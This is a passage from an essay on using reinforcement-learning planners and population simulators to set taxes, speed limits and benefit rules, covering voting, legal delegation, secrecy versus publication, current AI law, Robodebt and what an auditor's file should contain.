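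The people affected could vote instead, and Koster and colleagues' Democratic AI experiment showed that a planner can learn to win such votes. The main objection is that a majority may choose a rule that hurts everyone else. In the table, the winning rule leaves the poorest group with 12 when another rule would give it 18. Similarly, in Karten and colleagues' simulated elections, two of three workers kept voting for each other at the third's expense.

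A vote may also fail to produce a stable winner. Suppose three groups divide 30 units of revenue by majority vote. A split of 15, 15 and 0 loses to one of 20, 0 and 10, which the first and third groups prefer. The second split loses to one of 0, 12 and 18, which loses to the original. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. Some of the people affected, such as children and future generations, cannot vote.

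One protection is a minimum that no objective or vote can override. If the law in the example guaranteed the poorest group 15, it would allow only one of the three rules. The guarantee has to be harder to change than the rule, or the same majority could remove it.

Another approach is to train a planner under many objectives and let people choose from the results. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for climate policy with a simulator called JUSTICE, which divides the world into 12 regions. Each region decides every year from 2015 to 2300 how far to cut emissions and how much to invest. Biswas and colleagues trained the regions with 100 different pairs of weights on two goals, lower temperatures and higher world output. They kept the 22 policies for which no other policy was at least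 as good on both goals and better on one.

They highlighted one policy that favours the climate, one that favours the economy and a compromise. The compromise spread emissions most evenly among regions. The climate policy spread them less evenly, possibly because poorer countries had to limit emissions while they still needed to grow. Under the economic policy, rich countries probably increased their emissions. A negotiator who saw only each policy's effects on temperature and economic output would not know which countries bear the burden.

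The people who write a menu of policies still have a lot of power. Biswas and colleagues chose a "climate" policy that was slightly warmer than the coolest available because it gave much higher output. That choice is sensible, but it is a value judgement. Their "compromise" policy leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2300, and many countries would dispute that label. Fairness between regions was not one of the goals, so the planner never searched for policies that did well on it.

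The method can also miss good options, because JUSTICE adds up weighted scores for its goals. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced policy scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4, and at least one of the extremes totals 5 or more. The balanced policy would never have the highest total, so training would not select for it, although neither extreme beats it on both goals.

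All the regions in JUSTICE also receive the same reward, as if every country cared only about the world total. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tested the menu with real negotiators. Even so, I think a menu is the best of these approaches for a national tax, provided that elected representatives choose from it and the law sets the minimum protections before training begins. The menu should show what each group gains or loses, and opposition parties should be able to add their own objectives.

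### What a legislature may hand over

The simplest option is for the legislature to enact a finished tax schedule that a planner has produced. The planner's role is then advisory, and the law treats the schedule like any other bill. The harder legal question is whether a legislature may let a learned function set future rates.

Tennessee's speed limit law shows how narrow such a transfer can be. State law sets a maximum of 70 miles per hour on interstate highways, according to the Tennessee Highway Safety Office's *What is considered speeding?*. Under the statute reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, the transport department may lower a limit where "an engineering and traffic investigation" shows that public safety requires it, and must post signs giving notice. The legislature therefore fixed the ceiling, the purpose, the kind of evidence and the need for notice.

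The software applies further rules that the learned policy cannot change. When traffic is slowing, the speed limit may drop by no more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Posted limits must also stay close to the speed of traffic, so that officials can easily explain them to drivers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some more ambitious ways of smoothing traffic. Across all signs, the software left the learned policy's choice unchanged 81 per cent of the time in one direction and 87 per cent in the other. Most corrections were at signs where the local maximum was below 70 miles per hour, a restriction the training had ignored. Without these corrections, the system would have posted unlawful speeds every day.

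American federal law gives Congress broad freedom to delegate rate-setting. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences between domestic and foreign production costs, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to require a numerical cap when Congress lets an agency raise money. A statute that directed an agency to maximise a specified welfare formula might therefore be valid, though no court appears to have ruled on one.

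The French constitution is stricter. Article 34 says that statute must set the rules on the base, rates and collection of every tax, and Article 72-2 lets local authorities set rates only within statutory limits. The French parliament could enact a learned schedule, or perhaps let a town use a planner to set rates within a narrow band, but it probably could not let a neural network set the national income tax.

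France also restricts systems that keep learning. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that public bodies may use algorithms to make individual decisions, but may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. A benefits office could use a policy that no longer changes if it met the other legal conditions. If the policy kept learning while in use, as Behdin and colleagues recommend, an official would have to approve each change.

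In my view, a statute that delegates rates to a learned function should specify at least the objective, a minimum and maximum for each rate, the largest change allowed at one revision, and the office that adopts each new rule. It should also have an expiry date, so that the legislature has to decide whether to renew it.

### Equal treatment and legal certainty

A published tax schedule that applies to everyone can still be used to target one person. Every worker in the AI Economist faces the same tax rates, but the planner can see what each one earned the year before. In the economy with four workers, only the most skilled builder was directly subject to the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins, so the planner could target that builder by changing that rate. A real planner could do the same to a large company. The law could prevent this by requiring each bracket to contain a minimum number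 of taxpayers.

Equal treatment also restricts experiments. A government may want to set different rates in similar regions to measure how people respond, but this deliberately treats similar people differently. The trial would be easier to defend in court if the legislature had authorised it, limited its length and assigned the regions by lottery.

Legal certainty means that people can find out what the law requires before they act. How long a rule must last to meet this standard depends on what people have to decide. A driver needs only a few seconds to respond to a new speed limit, so limits can change every 30 seconds if the signs are clear. Someone who trains for a profession or builds a factory is planning for decades. If a tax changed unpredictably every year, each change might be lawful, but such people still couldn't plan. They could at least plan for the worst case if the statute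 limited how far the rates could move.

### Conditions for simulating a population

Whether a government has the legal authority to enact a rule is a separate question from whether it may base that rule on a simulation of the people it governs. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for simulations that use language models to represent citizens.

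Luo and colleagues want governments to stop treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Records of such a group's behaviour partly reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches them perfectly may still mislead. If a group has had little access to banks, for example, a simulation may show its members ignoring a savings scheme that they would use. Once that result is in an official report, later modellers may use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues would require builders to check the model against what the community reports, and to state prominently which groups it does not cover.

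Another condition is that the people being simulated should take part. Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, to help test the model, and to have a formal chance to dispute how officials interpret it. Showing them the finished results is not enough, because by then someone else has made those choices.

I think this condition needs a qualification. Luo and colleagues count any mismatch between the model and a community's own account as a failure of the model. That is reasonable when tenants explain why they would refuse a renovation, but it works badly when the group gains by misleading the planner, as a trade association might if asked how much income its members hide. The people affected by a top tax rate include the rich, who can also afford to send experts to every meeting. Participants should be able to propose behaviour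 and challenge assumptions, but the size of a response should be estimated from evidence they do not control.

The remaining condition is accountability. When a rule does harm, the developer, the agency that ordered the simulation and the minister who relied on it can each blame the others. American law offers remedies when a policy disproportionately burdens protected groups, but Luo and colleagues point out that these require a decision traceable to an identifiable person or body. They propose recording who made each important choice and having someone other than the commissioning agency validate the model. These measures do not settle what to publish or how people can appeal.

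### When an accurate model is dangerous

Better validation would not remove all the risks, because an accurate model of a population also helps anyone who wants to control it. Luo and colleagues call this the *dual-use* problem. Their example is a simulation of immigrants' behaviour, which could help a government design better support for them or find the most effective way to deport them.

The same problem arises in taxation. In the earlier example of a government that wants only revenue, the best rate was $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the elasticity. A planner that could tax groups separately would charge 91 per cent to a group with an elasticity of 0.1 and 50 per cent to a group with an elasticity of 1. The first group pays the higher rate because its members cannot easily move, work less or hire an accountant. The government can take more from such people if the simulator identifies them more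 accurately.

Zheng and colleagues raise a related worry, that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and then present the result as an AI's finding. They published their code partly so that others could inspect it, after outside reviewers had agreed that the research was safe to release. Publishing the code makes this deception harder, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. If a simulator is built on detailed personal records, a legal ban on using it for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement, would protect the people in those records more than publishing the code would. A later government could repeal the ban, so the safest course is to leave out any personal detail that the rule does not need.

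### The cost of refusing better models

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that governments already rely on models few people understand. Many of the climate models that inform international negotiations use a single objective, and some require costly software licences, as Biswas and colleagues point out. JUSTICE is open to inspection and shows several objectives. Anyone who rejects it because its assumptions are debatable should apply the same standard to the older models.

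Policies made without any model can be worse. Gilbert describes seeing four men in Downing Street draft a policy overnight for the government to announce in the morning. A larger failure was Britain's 2014 reform of probation, the supervision of offenders after release. The government moved much of the work to private companies and paid them partly by results, without a pilot and against the objections of probation staff. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22 per cent more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

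This is good evidence against untested policy but weaker evidence for simulation. Gilbert says that anyone working in the field could have explained why the scheme would fail, because data on reoffending took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. A pilot or a serious conversation with staff might have revealed these problems, so the example supports Luo and colleagues' demand for participation as much as it supports better models.

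Still, refusing to use a better model also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. If learned speed limits prevent crashes, a state that waits for perfect evidence will have more crashes. The sensible comparison is with the method officials would otherwise use, and a government can make it before giving a planner any authority. For about two months before the launch in Tennessee, the learned policy received live traffic data and chose limits that no driver saw. A treasury could run a new simulator beside its existing model for several budgets and check which better predicts how people respond to the tax changes the legislature makes.

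## What must be published, audited and open to challenge

People have to know a rule before they can obey it, plan around it or dispute it, but the same knowledge helps them game it. Officials often respond by keeping details of the rules secret. New York City, for example, assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random lottery numbers. School officials have withheld the details from parents, partly because they feared parents would game the system.

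In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that officials invoke the fear of gaming too easily. They argue that publishing a factor used in a rule invites serious gaming only under four conditions. The factor must be a loose stand-in for what officials want to know. People must be able to change it, and they must gain more than they lose by doing so. The change must also make them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

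A family that hides its television from a poverty survey meets all four conditions. A job-seeker who takes a training course because the formula rewards it does not meet them all, because the government wanted job-seekers to take the course. People outside the government cannot change the planner's objective, the choice of training data or the type of model, so the risk of gaming is no reason to keep those secret.

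### The case for secrecy and its costs

Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret formula is sometimes the best available, when a more accurate one would be too hard or expensive to build. But they think this doesn't justify keeping a very inaccurate formula secret, because it wrongly rejects so many people that someone who games it may just be correcting a mistake. In the Kenyan phone experiment, publishing the standard formulas made them less accurate even though they were already weak predictors, which is evidence against that view.

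People still respond to a secret rule, though, by guessing what it is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to work out the secret formula behind the Schufa credit score. They also show how a nearly correct guess can do more harm than publishing the rule would.

Suppose a benefit office wants to accept families whose need score is 50 or more, and any family can raise its score by up to 10 points. If the office publishes a threshold of 60, every family that starts at 50 or more can reach it, and no others can. If the office instead keeps the threshold secret and families guess 58, those that start between 48 and 58 raise their scores to exactly 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The office then rejects all of them, including every family between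 50 and 60 that it wanted to accept, because they guessed two points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the *price of opacity*:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here $f$ is the office's rule, $\hat{f}$ is what people believe the rule to be, and each "err" is the share of people the office misjudges when it applies the first rule and people respond to the second. The price can be negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's own mistakes. In experiments with loan applications it could be large, and secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues on the unfairness that arises when some groups can learn more than others from past decisions. If a tax rule were secret, people who could afford an accountant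 would know the most about it.

An unpublished rule is also unfair to the people it binds, because they cannot deliberately comply with it or show that an official misapplied it. Secrecy can protect officials who have done their work badly. Cofone and Strandburg suggest watching for inconsistent justifications. If designers say they cannot publish a formula because ineligible people would get in, but it already accepts many ineligible people, they may have another reason for hiding it.

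The third option is to design a rule that still works when everyone knows it. The manipulation-robust formulas in Kenya did this with a modest loss of accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues say their model can also estimate, before a rule is published, the most performance that could be lost by publishing it. A legislature could demand that figure from any office that asks to keep a rule secret. People's responses can make a formula more accurate when eligible people find the rewarded behaviour easier to adopt than ineligible people do. Where nobody has measured how hard each behaviour is to change, a government may have to settle for a cruder rule based on facts that people cannot easily alter.

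### Publishing the rule, the simulator and the enforcement model

A government can publish the rule without publishing everything behind it. The table shows a reasonable division.

| Item | What the public should see | What an independent auditor should also see |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and the conditions for changing it | Everything | Nothing further |
| The objective and the planner's options | Everything | Nothing further |
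| The simulator | The code, with synthetic records | Results from the real records |
| The training data | Sources, dates and groups that are missing | The records, under privacy controls |
| The enforcement model | Its aims and its error rates for each group | The exact criteria and weights |

Companies that supply the software may object that it is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a government orders a custom-built system, because the government is already paying for the innovation. It can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

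Salesforce, where Trott and colleagues developed their pandemic simulator, restricted access to it. According to Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, anyone who wanted the code had to state their name, affiliation and intended use and accept a code of conduct. The public website presented findings but did not let visitors try out policies. An outside human-rights assessment had warned, among other things, that officials might adjust the settings until the simulator produced the policy they wanted.

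Those restrictions make sense for research that its developers do not want used in governing. Once a government relies on a simulator, the same restrictions would hinder the people most likely to notice such adjustments. Opposition parties and outside researchers should be able to change an assumption and rerun the program.

One risk of publishing the simulator is that a trade association could use it to calculate how much income its members should hold back during a trial to lower next year's tax rate. But secrecy would give limited protection, because large firms could build a rough version themselves.

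The case for secrecy is strongest for the enforcement model, which picks the tax returns that inspectors check. It does not change what anyone owes, so people can comply without knowing how it works. If a tax office announced that it checked every expense claim above £5,000 and none below, it would receive many claims just under £5,000. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) recommends publishing coarse guidelines instead of exact audit criteria, provided the public can still hold the office to account. The office could say that it checks 2 per cent of returns at random and otherwise concentrates on unusually large claims.

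The office can publish the model's mistakes without helping evaders. Suppose the model flags 1,000 returns from self-employed people and 1,000 from employees, and inspectors find nothing wrong with 700 of the first group and 300 of the second. Cofone and Strandburg propose that every office disclose such figures first. An unexplained gap between groups would then justify demanding more information. The office also needs the random checks, because they reveal evaders the model misses.

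A tax schedule has no error rate of this kind because it does not sort people into eligible and ineligible. The nearest equivalent is a comparison of each income group's actual response with the response the simulator predicted.

### What reasons a government can give for a learned rule

A citizen may want to know how a rule applies to them, why the government chose it and how it might change. A government that uses a planner can answer some of these questions much better than the rest.

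In the AI Economist, each year's tax schedule has seven rates, from which anyone can work out a tax bill. The planner selected them from about 1.8 billion possible combinations, and Zheng and colleagues write that their simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the result. A legislature could still reasonably enact such a schedule, because the rule itself is clear and few voters know how officials arrived at the existing rates either.

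The problem is worse if a neural network resets the rates every year. People can still read this year's rates, but almost nobody could predict later rates from the network's weights.

Simpler policies reduce this problem. In the pandemic study, Trott and colleagues chose policies in which the probability that state $i$ picks restriction level $j$ is

$$\pi(j) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_k o_k W_{kj} + b_{ij}\Big)$$

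where $o_k$ is the value of input $k$, such as the number of people infected, $W_{kj}$ is a weight that all the states share, and $b_{ij}$ is the state's own leaning towards that level. When input $k$ rises by one unit, the odds of level $j$ over level $l$ change by a factor of $e^{W_{kj}-W_{lj}}$. If the two weights differ by 0.7, the odds double. Anyone with the weights can therefore check that the policy favours stricter measures as infections rise and looser ones as vaccinations do.

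Trott and colleagues warn against reading too much into explanations of learned policies, because a plausible explanation may not hold in new conditions. The weights show only how a policy reacts, so a reader still has to judge whether the reaction is sensible.

If officials say only that the network gave a tax schedule the highest score, an opponent has nothing to check. Officials can find better reasons by experimenting in the simulator. For each tax bracket, they could raise and lower the rate by five points, retrain the simulated citizens and publish what happens to each group's income. In the AI Economist, such a test showed that a higher rate on high incomes reduced what poorer workers earned from selling wood and stone. An opponent can look for a similar effect in real markets and dispute the claim if it is absent.

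### Simplicity and measured welfare

Zheng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the simplicity of a tax and the welfare it produces. Their simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of complicated taxes. The simulated workers have the exact rates and long practice with them, so a complicated tax causes much less confusion in the simulation than it would among real people.

The one-citizen example shows how confusion could reverse the ranking. Suppose a complicated formula sets the tax rate at 0.25, which gives the government a payoff of 0.125 in the simulator. A simple rule sets the rate at 0.20, for a payoff of 0.12, so the formula ranks higher. But if real citizens cannot follow the formula and expect a rate of 0.30, they earn only 0.70, and the government's payoff falls to 0.1125, below the simple rule's 0.12. If they expect 0.20, they earn 0.80 and the payoff rises to 0.1375,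 but only because they worked more than they would have if they had known the true rate.

A builder could ask volunteers to calculate their tax under each rule, then give the simulated citizens the same misunderstandings before comparing scores. The builder could also train planners with two, four and seven tax brackets and publish the score for each, so legislators can see how much measured welfare they would give up for a simpler tax. The loss may be small, as it was when a formula replaced the network in the common-pool games. As Trott and colleagues note, designers can also limit how often or how sharply the policy changes during training.

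### What current law covers

Laws on artificial intelligence mostly deal with decisions about particular people, so they often miss a planner that designs a general rule.

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It does not include designing tax schedules or benefit formulas, so a planner that only recommends a general rule appears not to be covered, though a system that applies the rule to individual claimants may be. A system that learns to set speed limits might also be covered, because the list includes safety components used in managing road traffic.

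Before using a benefit system listed in the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights. People can demand an explanation of decisions made with such a system that significantly affect them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so a builder should check which date now applies.

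The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused mobile-phone contract, that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The explanation must be understandable and describe how the system actually used the person's data.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer affected people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, which could include an agency's decision to set a rule. The memorandum does not bind Congress or the states, so it does not apply to Tennessee's speed limits.

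Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is government policy rather than statute, requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A finance ministry's planner might well need such a record. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions, but a tax schedule that parliament enacts is not an administrative decision.

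Older law on rule-making may matter more. American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and courts can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. An agency would struggle to defend a rule if its only reason was a high score in a simulator. These duties do not apply to a legislature that enacts the schedule itself, so any statute that authorises a planner should include its own publication requirements.

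### Appeals that reach the rule

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use reinforcement learning, appeals corrected single cases but left a faulty rule in place. From 2015, officials looked for overpaid benefits by dividing a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months and correctly claim benefits for the other six. The calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and the person could be billed for money they had been entitled to.

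From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people.

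A learned benefit formula could spread an error just as widely. Officials should have to publish appeal outcomes, and to review the formula when tribunals keep overturning decisions for the same reason. People also need a way to challenge the formula without waiting for it to produce a wrong bill.

### The file an auditor should demand

Before a government adopts a learned rule, an independent auditor should receive a file with eight entries. The last column shows what they would be for the AI Economist's tax when the planner maximises equality times productivity. Two are empty because Zheng and colleagues never intended the tax for real use.

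| Entry | What it should contain | The AI Economist's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The formula, who approved it and what it leaves out | Equality times productivity, with no weight on effort |
| Levers | What the planner can change, how far and how often | Seven tax rates, from 0 to 100 per cent, every year |
| Citizen model | Citizens' goals, actions and information, with the evidence for each | Four or ten workers who maximise utility, with 50 possible actions |
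| Omitted responses | Known reactions that the simulated citizens cannot have | Evasion, emigration and relabelling |
| Tests failed | Every failure, including those the builders later fixed | No significant gain over the Saez or US tax on this objective in the 2020 trial with people |
| Baseline comparison | The score of the best simple rule, tuned with equal care | 12 per cent above the tuned Saez tax with four workers |
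| Revision triggers | The dates and signals that force a review | None |
| Responsible official | A named person with the power to suspend the rule | None |

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar document for learning systems in general. The document has sections on the system's basic details, what it optimises, its place among institutions, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers also have to explain how people can contest the system's decisions.

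Two of its features would improve the auditor's file. A changelog records each update and the reason for it, which matters for a rule that changes every few years. A suggested trigger for review would let a defined group of affected people demand an audit.

Gilbert and colleagues also ask designers about effects that the system does not model. They mention routing apps that predicted a short cut through Los Gatos, a town in California, which helped congest its roads. A comparable effect of a tax would be a new industry of advisers who sell ways to avoid it.

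The template is weaker on strategic behaviour. Designers must list known failures in the field and explain why learning is better than a hand-designed policy, but they don't have to report which tests their own system failed or how well a well-tuned simple rule scored. The template also allows an organisation to be the responsible party, but after Robodebt a government should name a person.

Luo and colleagues propose a report on each simulated population. Developers would record who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why they considered that validation sufficient. They would also state who is qualified to interpret the results, and add successes and failures as governments use the simulation. The auditor's file should include the consultation record and the history of use. A report on the simulator alone would omit the policy settings the rule can change,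 the alternatives to the rule and the official who can withdraw it.

Developers would write both kinds of report themselves. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in an earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, that outsiders should be able to audit the design choices and challenge them in court. For a learned tax, an auditor could start by retraining the planner using only the file. If the resulting rates differ widely from the proposed ones, either the file is incomplete or the rule depends on luck in training. The auditor should then test the proposed rule against one of the omitted responses, such as hiding income. The official named in the file should have to answer the auditor's findings in public before the legislature votes.
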